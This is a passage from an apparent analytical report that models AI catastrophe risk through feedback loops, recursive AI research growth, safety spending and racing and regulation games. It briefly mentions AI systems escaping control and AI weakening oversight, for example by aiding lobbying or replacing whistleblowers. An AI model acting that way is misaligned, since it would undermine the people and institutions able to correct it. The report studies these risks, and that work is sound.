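A stronger response keeps capacity lower, but shorter delays are then enough to make the system unstable. Amplifying the public reaction, as WillPetillo and colleagues recommend, would therefore destabilise the system in this model unless governments also acted faster.

The limit depends on an unrealistic feature of the equations. When limits overshoot, the gap becomes negative, so capacity shrinks and the rules loosen, but real developers don't forget how to build what they have already built. If capacity can't fall and the rules never loosen, rules with longer lags can also stop growth, but at a much higher level. With k = 2a and no rules at the start, capacity stops growing at 2.9 times its initial level if the lag is three months, and at about 8 times, after 15 months, if the lag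 is six months. With a one-year lag, growth continues for four and a half years and capacity rises more than a thousandfold. With a lag of more than about 14 months, growth never stops.

Many safety rules take longer than that. *Engineering a Safer World*, an essay that applies Nancy Leveson's book of the same name to AI, quotes her warning that standards can take years to develop and may fall behind current technology. Leveson treats this as a general problem of control loops. She prefers company managers to take responsibility for safety, with government stepping in where they fail. In the equation, a company that can stop its own deployment within a week has a very short lag, but it also has commercial reasons to respond weakly.

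The relevant lag is the time from noticing a danger to restraining it, which can be shorter than the time it takes to pass a law. A legislature might spend three years giving a regulator the power to halt releases, but the regulator can then respond to later dangers within days. A regulator can also act on a forecast of capabilities instead of waiting for test results, which removes part of the lag if the forecast is good.

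The calculation uses the length of tasks that AI can complete, which is not a measure of danger and whose growth may speed up or slow down for reasons unrelated to regulation. It also uses a fixed lag, although the catastrophe example showed that the spread of lags matters as well as the average. It has no hazard, so it can't give the probability of a catastrophe before the gap closes. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that governance can steer AI development as well as slow it, and that strict rules in one country may push development into countries with weaker oversight. A single limiter can't represent either of these effects.

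The strength of the response may also fall as AI becomes more capable. The essay on Leveson's work divides control into sensing, understanding, deciding and acting, and argues that AI can interfere with all four. For instance, AI systems could help companies lobby regulators, or replace employees who would have become whistleblowers. In the equations, k would then decline as C rises. A government's response could start out strong enough and later fall below the threshold, even if its policies stayed the same.

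### Loops as a route to catastrophe

So far, this report has covered how feedback changes the probability of a catastrophe with another cause, such as an AI system escaping control. Feedback might also cause the catastrophe itself. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts the usual "decisive" hypothesis, in which a superintelligent AI causes a sudden disaster, with an "accumulative" one. In the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions caused by AI gradually weaken society until a further shock leads to a collapse from which it can't recover.

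Some of the disruptions reinforce themselves. Governments increase surveillance, citizens resist, and governments respond with more surveillance, which weakens democratic institutions. Automation benefits people who can afford to adapt, which widens the economic gap and makes it harder for everyone else to adapt. The disruptions also make each other worse. In Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, fabricated media have destroyed trust, and insecure household devices have become tools for cyberattacks. An AI-driven attack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, unrest spreads, and countries that no longer trust each other can't coordinate a recovery.

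Other accounts of gradual catastrophe also rely on feedback loops. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a self-reinforcing dependence in which AI sets the pace of business and people need more AI to keep up. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) warns that feedback that now protects people could fail. Governments and companies have reasons to look after people's interests because they need human workers, and those reasons weaken as AI replaces the workers.

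Drawing these arguments as one-way chains leaves out their main point. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) represents gradual loss of control as a flowchart that runs from capable AI through widespread use and job losses to people being unable to afford basic needs. A Bayesian network could represent these steps, but without links from later steps to earlier ones, it couldn't show why the process becomes harder to stop. Carlsmith's six premises don't cover most of this route, because they require AI systems that seek power in unintended ways.

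Kasirzadeh supports the hypothesis with an argument and a scenario, but no measurements. A scenario can show that a chain of events is conceivable, but someone could write an equally detailed one in which society recovers. Kasirzadeh calls for system dynamics simulations to test and refine the hypothesis, and for checking those models against historical data and controlled experiments.

A small example shows what such a simulation would be looking for. Let x be the share of essential services that aren't working. Repairs reduce x at a rate r, but failures also spread, because hospitals need electricity and power companies need working communications:

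x′ = −rx + bx².

Failures die out if x is below r/b and spread if it is above. If b and r are both 0.5 a month, society recovers from any partial failure. If years of distrust, insecurity and unemployment then reduce r to 0.1, the threshold falls to 20%. A blackout that disables 30% of services, which would have been temporary before, now spreads until everything fails. Restoring r to 0.4 wouldn't be enough to recover from a total failure, because that requires r to exceed 0.5.

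To support the accumulative hypothesis, a realistic simulation would have to show that AI lowers r faster than societies rebuild it. The collapse should disappear when the modeller removes the links between the disruptions. If it doesn't, a single large disruption is enough to explain the result without accumulation. The same shock should also be survivable early in the run and fatal later. These results would have to hold across a wide range of inputs, because a modeller who is free to choose the strength of every loop can produce a collapse in almost any system.

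The model would also need to reproduce recoveries. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisational collapses didn't end humanity, and replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. But most economies and supply chains recovered from that shock. A model in which the pandemic caused permanent collapse would have reinforcing loops that are too strong or repairs that are too weak.

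Kasirzadeh also answers the objection that accumulated risks are too complex to track, arguing that their complexity is a reason to monitor them closely and look for early warning signs. The small example suggests that slower recovery from minor failures is one such sign, since the typical recovery time rises from two months to ten when r falls from 0.5 to 0.1. If AI is eroding society's resilience in this way, recovery from ordinary blackouts, cyberattacks and market shocks should take increasingly long, well before any of them becomes a catastrophe.

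## Growth models in which AI speeds up AI research

In the two-equation model of capacity and limits, capacity reinforced itself at a rate that the modeller fixed in advance. Growth economists try to explain such rates by asking how much research it takes to improve a technology, and whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder. For AI, the answers determine whether the research loop accelerates until it meets physical limits or gradually slows, and so how long governments have to react.

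### The threshold between accelerating and fading growth

Let S be software efficiency, meaning the AI capability that developers get from a given amount of computing power, and let R be the research input. A standard growth equation is

S′ = R × S^(1 − β).

The parameter β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With β = 1, each doubling of S halves the growth rate that the same research input produces.

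The loop closes when AI does the research. If a fixed stock of chips can run twice as many AI researchers whenever efficiency doubles, R is proportional to S. Choosing the units so that R = S gives a growth rate of

S′/S = S^(1 − β).

If β is below 1, growth speeds up as S rises. If β is above 1, S keeps growing but ever more slowly. Each doubling takes 2^(β − 1) times as long as the one before. Here are three runs in which the first doubling takes a year:

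| | β = 0.49 | β = 1 | β = 1.26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling, relative to the last | 30% shorter | the same | 20% longer |
| Fifth doubling | 2.9 months | 12 months | 25 months |
| Time until S is 32 times its initial level | 33 months | 5 years | 7.4 years |
| Time until S is 1,024 times its initial level | 39 months | 10 years | 26 years |

In the first run, S becomes infinite after 40 months, so the equation must fail before then. The runs are also hard to tell apart early on. They are identical at one year, and the second doubling takes 8 to 14 months, depending on the run.

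Researchers also need chips for experiments, which can weaken the loop. Suppose R = L^a × C^(1 − a), where L is research labour and C is computing power for experiments. If AI supplies the labour and C is fixed, growth accelerates only if β is below a. When a = 0.5, the explosive first run becomes almost exactly exponential, and each doubling is only 1% shorter than the last.

A loop below the threshold can still speed up software progress permanently without setting off an explosion. If computing power grows steadily, replacing a fixed human workforce with AI researchers eventually multiplies the growth rate of S by β/(β − a). When a is 0.5, the growth rate doubles if β is 1 and triples if β is 0.75.

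### Three models of the loop

Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023) and the GATE model (2025) from Epoch AI, a research group, both start with an estimate of the computing power needed to train an AI that can do all cognitive work. They divide software and hardware research into many tasks. AI takes over more of these tasks as "effective compute" (training compute multiplied by software efficiency) rises. Research then raises efficiency with diminishing returns, much as in the equation above. GATE also models how much the economy invests in chips, so automation raises output, which funds more automation.

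Davidson's model originally predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2040. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), newer data on chips and algorithms move its median to the late 2020s or early 2030s, while GATE's median parameters give 2034. Takeoff speed depends heavily on how much computation is needed to train AGI. If training takes about 10³¹ operations with 2020 algorithms, Davidson gives a 40% chance that takeoff lasts less than a year and a 70% chance that it lasts less than three. His central estimate of the training requirement was 100,000 times higher, which makes takeoff slower.

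Neither model was designed to describe what happens once AI has taken over all AI research. Davidson and Houlden studied that stage separately in 2025, using r = 1/β, so growth accelerates when r is above 1. Their central estimate of r was about 1.2, but their evidence was compatible with values on either side of 1, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. In the simple equation, an r of 1.2 makes each doubling 11% shorter than the last, while an r of 0.4 makes each one almost three times as long as the last.

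The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, divides research skill into coding and "research taste". Better coding lets a company run experiments sooner, but the company then runs short of chips. Better taste means choosing more informative experiments and learning more from each, so the same chips produce more progress. The group therefore expects taste to drive any intelligence explosion. Whether it does depends on estimates of how much more a top researcher gets from an experiment than a median researcher does, how fast AI's taste improves, and how quickly ideas get harder to find.

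In the median case of the December 2025 estimates, if only taste improved, each doubling of AI's contribution to research would take 20% longer than the last, and progress would fade as in the third run in the table. But doublings got shorter in 38% of simulations. In 17% of all simulations, they shortened at least as fast as in the group's earlier model, where each took about 0.7 times as long as the last. Growth in computing power and better coding can still produce a fast takeoff when taste alone would not.

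*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) revised the model in August. One new method estimates the date of full coding automation by extrapolating "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, assumed that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and put full automation at an uplift of 20. Reaching 20 takes about 4.2 doublings, which gives a date of May 2028. After also considering other evidence, the three forecasters gave medians of November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030.

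The AI Futures Project also began to simulate the training run of the leading model, because a company has to train a model before it benefits from most software improvements. This slows takeoff somewhat. New evidence led Lifland to make two changes that speed it up. He estimated that a top researcher gets 4 times as much from each experiment as the median researcher, up from 3.7, and he assumed that AI's research taste improves slightly faster.

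All these dates assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. The group explicitly adopted this assumption in August, acknowledging that it had not been clear before about whether its forecasts allowed for government intervention. An analyst who uses these dates in a risk model therefore has to add the regulatory response separately.

### What METR's measurements reveal about the loop

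Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that METR's time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

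In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons themselves were much less certain, and a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3. He could not test whether METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks, a bias that could change the doubling time too.

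Equal proportional increases in the length of tasks AI can complete, measured in human time, don't always represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take people 30 minutes. It is therefore much easier for an AI system to go from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks. A system could improve quickly over the first range without any change in the underlying rate of research.

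More fundamentally, the doubling time measures the loop's output, which is only weak evidence of the loop's strength. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) shows that steady exponential growth can occur without AI speeding up research. In its model, algorithms improve in proportion to the computing power available for experiments, and halving the growth of computing power halves the growth of time horizons. The model assumes that a software-only explosion can't happen, yet it fits the same steady trend. Even if the doubling time got shorter, the cause could be companies buying chips faster.

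The tasks also cover coding better than judgement, which matters if research taste drives the feedback loop. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the horizons don't carry over to real work. At 80% reliability, horizons extrapolated from a general capability index were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its internal research and 41 times as long as Google's. This is a strong reason not to treat "27 hours" as the length of research project that a company can hand over to AI. But an assistant that handles only short tasks can still speed up researchers a lot.

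METR made a more direct estimate in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It thought Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reported the figure on Anthropic's internal capability index as 1.9. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the attribution to AI, and METR itself thought much of that evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

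*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much AI would have to speed up research labour for overall progress to double. Capability grows through both software and training compute. If the two had contributed equally and only software sped up, software progress would have to triple for overall progress to double, and Cotra considers a software speed-up of 2.5 to 3 times reasonable. If labour and experiments matter equally for software, labour has to speed up by the square of the software speed-up. Allowing for uncertainty about AI's share, Cotra estimates an initial labour speed-up of 4 to 9 times. This has to keep rising as ideas get harder to find, so the estimate for today is about 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times. The two figures are close, but Cotra's depends on the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally,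 and staff may misjudge how much AI helps them.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR observed no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration, and Cotra warns that the gains could compound very quickly. Both are good reasons to take an explosion seriously, but a threefold speedup in software progress doesn't establish that the loop is above the threshold. The equation also gives that speedup below the threshold, with β = 0.75 and a = 0.5. The rate rises at first in either case. The two cases would differ in whether it keeps rising without faster growth in computing power after AI has taken over most of the work.

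The AI Futures Project used METR's estimate to correct its own model. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, interpret the estimate as a 1.7-fold speed-up in progress from AI alone. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. When they kept only the simulated histories that matched the new figure, the median date for an AI that makes all human researchers redundant was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, and all the forecasters now expect such an AI in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development.

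An observation this improbable under the model is also evidence against it. The forecasters looked for the mistake but reached no firm conclusion. If the model's structure is wrong, the surviving histories may match November's speed-up for the wrong reasons, which would make them a poor guide to what follows.

### Why a six-week delay postpones capabilities by days

ABC News reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) that Anthropic is delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Model to calculate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

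The delay applies to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data, and other research continues. Researchers keep improving algorithms during the six weeks, and the later training run benefits from those improvements. What the company loses is the help that the new model would have given its researchers in the meantime. If research would run at speed v₂ with the new model and runs at v₁ without it, a delay of D days sets progress back by

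D × (1 − v₁/v₂).

For D = 42, the formula gives a setback of 2 to 3 days if the new model would make research 5% to 8% faster. The formula simplifies the AI Futures Model, but it shows that the setback is small because the assumed speedup is small and research continues during the delay. If the new model would double the speed of research, the same six-week delay would set research back three weeks. If research also stopped during the delay, the setback would be nearly the full six weeks.

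A "waiting period" targets the feedback loop more directly by barring a company from using a new model to improve later models for a set time after developing it. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait throughout takeoff would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. For a wait of 60 to 90 days, the estimates are about two months and 3.5 to 5 months. Delaying a single model can't set progress back by more than the wait itself, so the longer delays must accumulate over successive generations of models. The wait also holds a company back more as takeoff speeds up, because the model it must set aside is then much better than the one it may use.

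These estimates measure only time. They leave out the possibility that six weeks of work on security and alignment could make the next model safer, even if it arrives almost on schedule. Analysts often enter a pause in a static model as an equal delay to catastrophe, and the estimates show that this shortcut is wrong.

### Societies that buy more safety as they grow richer

In the growth models so far, the only feedback is from AI to AI research. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell add a balancing loop in which technology creates danger but also makes people rich enough to pay for protection. They conclude that faster growth typically lowers the probability that a catastrophe ever happens, even if it raises the hazard in the short run.

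A simplified version of their model shows how. Let A be the level of technology and x the share of potential consumption that society keeps, giving up the rest for safety. Then

consumption = A × x

hazard = k × A^p × x^q.

The hazard rises with technology and falls when society gives up consumption. Society chooses x so that the welfare lost by giving up a little more consumption equals the value of the extra safety. That loss depends on γ, which describes how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. A 1% rise in consumption is worth the same to everyone if γ = 1, but half as much to people who are twice as rich if γ = 2.

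Once society starts to buy safety, and if the value it places on the future stays constant, the best choice makes the hazard proportional to

A^(−(γ − 1)(q − p)/(γ − 1 + q)).

The hazard therefore falls as technology advances if γ is above 1 and q is above p. The first condition means that as people get richer, they mind giving up a given share of their consumption less. The second means that sacrifices reduce danger more strongly than technology increases it.

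Take γ = 2, p = 1 and q = 3, and suppose society buys no safety until technology has reached four times today's level:

| Technology | Share of consumption kept | Consumption | Annual hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 0.1% |
| 4 | 100% | 4 | 0.4% |
| 16 | 50% | 8 | 0.2% |
| 64 | 25% | 16 | 0.1% |

The hazard rises and then falls. Aschenbrenner and Trammell call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern that economists have proposed for inequality and pollution. Consumption grows throughout, although society gives up a growing share of its potential consumption for safety.

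In this example, faster growth shortens the time society spends at each level of technology without changing the hazard at that level. The total hazard over all future years is 0.011 divided by the annual growth rate of technology. At 2% growth the total is 0.55, which means a 42% chance that catastrophe ever happens. At 4% growth, the chance is 24%. Without safety spending, the hazard would keep rising and catastrophe would be certain at either growth rate.

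The result depends on society responding in time. Suppose it sets its safety spending according to the technology of five years ago:

| Annual growth of technology | Risk with an immediate response | Risk with a five-year lag |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 42% | 46% |
| 10% | 10% | 17% |
| 20% | 5% | 15% |
| 40% | 3% | 20% |
| 80% | 1% | 56% |

With the lag, faster growth reduces risk up to about 20% a year and increases it beyond that. The turning point comes when the growth rate multiplied by the lag is about 1, close to the limit on workable lags in the system dynamics equation. For a technology that doubles every year, further acceleration reduces risk only if the lag is below about 17 months. At the growth rates of ordinary economies, a five-year lag matters little, so we can't use economic history to judge whether safety spending would keep up with AI.

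Speed may also be dangerous in itself, for instance because developers have less time to test each system. Faster growth leaves total risk unchanged if the hazard is proportional to the growth rate. But if the hazard rises with the square of the growth rate, increasing growth from 2% to 4% raises total risk from 42% to 67%. Aschenbrenner and Trammell accept that acceleration can raise total risk, but only if its direct contribution to risk is large enough. Whether it is large enough in the case of AI is disputed.

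In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones considers a society that can't buy safety and can only decide when to stop. In his main example, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% annual risk of extinction until society stops using it to advance further. Society should continue until a year of life is worth 10 times a year's consumption, the ratio of the two rates. Jones estimates that a year of life is worth about 6 times a year's consumption today. With γ = 1, it takes 40 years to reach 10 times, by which point people are 55 times richer and have run a 33% risk of extinction. With γ = 2, society should stop after 4.5 years, when people are 57% richer and the cumulative risk is about 4%.

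Faster growth has the opposite effect in this model. If AI raised consumption by 20% a year at the same hazard, the society with γ = 2 would continue for 5.5 years and accept a risk of 5.3%. The risk depends on how many years AI progress continues, not on the level of technology reached, so faster growth makes the risk more worth taking. Jones also finds that people should accept much more risk if AI would cure diseases, because longer lives don't lose their value the way extra consumption does.

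In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones considers spending on safety. American regulators typically value preventing one death at about $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US output per person. This would justify very large spending if the money reduced the risk, but that is much harder to establish than how much people would pay.

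In all these models, the decision-maker is a society that counts the whole cost of a catastrophe. A developer bears only a small part of that cost and gets much of the profit from moving faster. If whoever sets the safety budget counts only a tenth of the harm, safety spending in the example starts when technology reaches about 13 times today's level instead of 4 times, and the hazard is 5.6 times as high at every technology level from then on. With 10% growth and no lag, the chance of catastrophe rises from 10% to 31%.

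## Games and simulated actors: racing and regulation

The growth models with safety spending treat society as a single actor weighing danger against wealth, but AI developers are separate companies, and how much testing each one does depends partly on what its rivals do. Game-theoretic models specify each actor's options and payoffs, then calculate what the actors choose when each responds to the others. Racing is therefore a result of the model, whereas many acyclic models take it as an input.

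### When risk-taking helps decide the winner

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, consider n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

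A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own.

Suppose no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e, so the cut gains it εse/µ. It costs ε/n, the extra chance of disaster multiplied by the chance that the team would have won anyway. The two balance when

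s = µ/(en),

so the probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. More teams raise the danger because a team that probably won't win has little to lose by cutting corners.

If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses a safety level s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take more risks. If all capabilities are public, only the gap Δ between the best two teams matters. To overtake, the runner-up must set its safety level Δ below the leader's, which is worthwhile if the leader's s × e is greater than Δ. The leader therefore reduces its safety to Δ/e, just low enough to discourage the attempt.

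With µ = 2, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

A race is safest when the teams don't know who is ahead, because a team that doesn't know it is behind has no special reason to take extra risks. When this information is public, a close race is dangerous even if both leading teams are very capable.

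However, extra teams can make the race safer when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took risks. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3.0% to 1.3%. If µ and e are both 0.5, the risk with two teams is lower with public information (67%) than with private information (78%).

In the model, the information is about which team is ahead, and each team can already work out how careful its rivals will be. So none of this is an argument against laws that make developers disclose incidents or safety practices.

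A commenter in *AI arms race*, a forum discussion of the model, objected that developers may need some safety work just to make their AI effective. The formulas can accommodate this. If half of the effort spent on safety also improves capability, the score becomes c − s/2, which has the same effect as doubling µ. For five teams with e = 1, µ = 1 and no information, this change lowers the risk from 80% to 60%.

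Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reach the equilibrium gradually, each cutting its safety a little in response to the others. This process is the reinforcing loop of racing, but the model includes only the equilibrium at its end. The model also has no regulator, and nothing goes wrong along the way that might lead the teams to reconsider.

### How long the race lasts

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, divide the race into W rounds. In each round, developers share a benefit b from selling their current products, and whoever finishes all the rounds first wins a much larger prize B. Safe developers pay a cost c every round. Unsafe developers avoid this cost and work s times as fast, but with probability p they suffer a setback that destroys all their winnings. In every round they also risk being detected and earning nothing for that round.

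A developer can always be safe, always be unsafe, or start safe and then copy what its rival did in the previous round. Developers don't plan ahead, but occasionally one compares its average payoff with another's. The higher the other's payoff is relative to its own, the more likely it is to switch to the other's strategy. This approach, evolutionary game theory, was developed for biology, where successful strategies spread by reproduction.

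In a short race, the final prize matters far more than the income from each round. Two safe developers each earn B/(2W) per round on average, and two unsafe ones earn s(1 − p)B/(2W). Universal safety therefore pays better if

p > 1 − 1/s.

But when a safe developer meets an unsafe one, the unsafe one takes the whole prize. In a population that is half safe and half unsafe, safety does better only if

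p > 1 − 1/(3s).

With s = 1.5, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%:

| Chance of a setback | Best for developers as a group | Behaviour that spreads | Effect of enforcing safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe | Harmful |
| 33% to 78% | Safe | Unsafe | Helpful |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe | Unnecessary |

With five developers instead of two, the middle range extends to 94%, because it takes only one unsafe developer to win the prize.

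The chance of detection doesn't appear in either threshold because an unsafe developer who is caught loses only one round's income, which is trivial compared with the prize. Han and colleagues find the same result even when the developer also loses its income in later rounds. A regulator that can only fine companies based on their current sales would therefore have little influence on a short race.

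In a long race, most of the developers' income comes from the individual rounds, so detection matters much more than speed. Developers can then stay safe even when being unsafe would earn them more as a group. With b = 4, c = 1 and no monitoring, being unsafe earns the group more if the chance of a setback is below 50%, but the strategy of copying one's rival can keep developers safe once that chance exceeds 25%. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should encourage risk-taking between these two values.

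That advice depends on whose losses count. "Welfare" in the model is the developers' average payoff, and a setback can destroy at most their winnings. Suppose each setback in the short race also causes the public losses nine times as large as what the developer would have won. The threshold above which universal safety is better then falls from 33% to 3.3%, while unsafe behaviour still spreads up to 78%. For a technology that could cause a catastrophe, the range in which regulation does harm almost disappears.

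The model also fixes the number of rounds and the chance of detection, so AI can't shorten the race by speeding up research, and a disaster can't lead anyone to tighten monitoring.

### Regulators who respond

*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) also treats regulators as players. Users decide whether to trust and adopt AI, developers decide whether to comply with safety rules, and regulators decide whether to pay for enforcement. In the basic version, enforcement costs a regulator money and brings it no benefit, so every regulator eventually stops enforcing the rules, however severe the penalties for developers.

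The outcome changes if governments reward regulators for catching unsafe developers. When unsafe AI is still somewhat useful, users keep adopting it, while developers and regulators cycle between strategies. Unsafe development makes enforcement worthwhile for regulators, which in turn makes compliance worthwhile for developers. Once compliance is widespread, regulators have few violators to catch, so they relax and unsafe development returns. This is the balancing loop between incidents and rules, but here it follows from the players' incentives instead of a table of response probabilities.

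The equations also determine the averages over a full cycle:

share of regulators enforcing = (cost of compliance) / (penalty)

share of developers unsafe = (cost of enforcement) / (net reward for catching one).

With the values that Alalawi and colleagues use to show the cycle, a third of regulators enforce and a third of developers are unsafe. Doubling the penalty halves the share of regulators who enforce but leaves a third of developers unsafe, because regulators enforce less once the threat of the penalty is enough to deter developers. Halving the cost of enforcement halves the share of unsafe developers.

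A model in which regulators don't adapt their enforcement leads to the opposite conclusion about penalties. *Trust or Check?* (2026) examines repeated dealings between developers and users, who choose among five strategies for when to adopt AI and how often to check its outputs. Stronger punishment makes safe development more attractive in the long run. Whether a model predicts that heavier fines reduce violations can therefore depend on whether it includes the regulator's response.

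Alalawi and colleagues also consider users who adopt AI only if the regulator has a good reputation. This can stop the cycle, because a regulator that relaxes enforcement loses the funding that comes with adoption. It works when enforcement costs the regulator 0.5 but not when enforcement costs 5, because adoption brings in only 4. However, users can discipline developers only by refusing to buy, which gives little protection if an AI system endangers people who never use it or if its developer uses it only internally.

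Users also have to learn which regulators are any good. Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, add commentators who can pay to investigate or save the money and guess. If they always report accurately on developers, users can rely on them, developers behave safely and formal regulation becomes unnecessary. If they instead choose for themselves, they investigate only when

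(share of users who listen) × (chance that a guess is wrong) × (reputation gained if right + reputation lost if wrong) > cost of investigating.

Suppose everyone listens, half of all guesses are wrong, and a commentator gains 5 for being right and loses 1 for being wrong. Investigating is then worth 3, which covers a cost of 0.5 but not 5. Balabanova and colleagues find that when these incentives are too weak, accurate reporting collapses and unsafe development increases. The formula also contains a reinforcing loop, because commentators have less reason to investigate when their audience stops listening.

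### Language models as players

In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had language models play the game between users, developers and regulators. Three copies of the same model, either GPT-4o or Mistral Large, received a description of the game and its payoffs and chose their moves without communicating. Some games lasted one round and others ten. The researchers varied the cost of enforcement, the reward for catching unsafe developers, and whether unsafe AI harmed users or was still slightly useful to them.

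In single-round games, letting users base their trust on the regulator's reputation made GPT-4o's players more trusting and compliant, even when enforcement was expensive. With Mistral Large, the same change led users to refuse trust, developers to act unsafely and regulators to be lax, even when enforcement was cheap, a condition under which the evolutionary model predicts full cooperation.

In ten-round games, the developers and regulators played by GPT-4o started out cooperative and became less so, while cooperation among Mistral Large's players dipped and then recovered. Telling just one player to be, for example, cautious or aggressive made distrust the main outcome in most single-round games with reputation, including those played by GPT-4o.

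These experiments can't show how people would respond to regulation, because the direction of the effect depends on which model a researcher picks. Both models also date from 2024 and are far weaker than current ones. Buscemi and colleagues suggest, as a hypothesis to test, that the players' choices reflect both the payoffs and attitudes learned from their training data. They also warn against automating AI governance.

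The experiments may become more relevant as AI systems themselves take part in such interactions. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) warn that systems which adapt to one another can create dangerous feedback loops. They recommend open-ended simulations of groups of AI agents, and studies of how well the simulations match real deployments.

### Models in which individual actors differ

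In an agent-based model, actors can differ in their resources, their caution and whom they deal with. Alalawi and colleagues simulate a very simple case, with 100 users, 100 developers and 100 regulators who meet at random.

Differences between individual companies can decide whether a race starts. Suppose each of five companies cuts its safety testing once a certain number of rivals have done so, and these thresholds are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The first company cuts its testing, which prompts the second, and so on until all five have cut. If the second company instead waits for two rivals, only the first ever cuts. The average threshold rises only from 2 to 2.2, so a model with five identical average companies would not show the difference.

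Alalawi and colleagues propose extending their model to competing regulatory blocs, where companies move to countries with more favorable rules and regulators copy more successful ones. This would capture the pressure of competition between regulators, which a model with a single regulator can't represent.

### What people do when they play the race

*Intelligence Rising* is a role-playing exercise in which teams represent the United States, China and two technology companies. Each turn represents about two years. Teams decide which AI research to pursue and choose up to two policy actions, and a facilitator works out the results, often by rolling dice. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports what three facilitators observed in 43 games between 2020 and 2024. At least 39 of the games included people who worked on AI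 development or governance or were training to do so.

New AI products in the game cause problems such as disinformation, which governments can use actions to reduce. Governments usually responded late and to the previous generation of technology. Some were still dealing with misinformation when companies were close to automating most jobs. Global stability typically fell from 7 out of 10 to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. Governments that acted strongly at the start sometimes lost interest later, and the facilitators thought it might take a warning shot to regain their attention.

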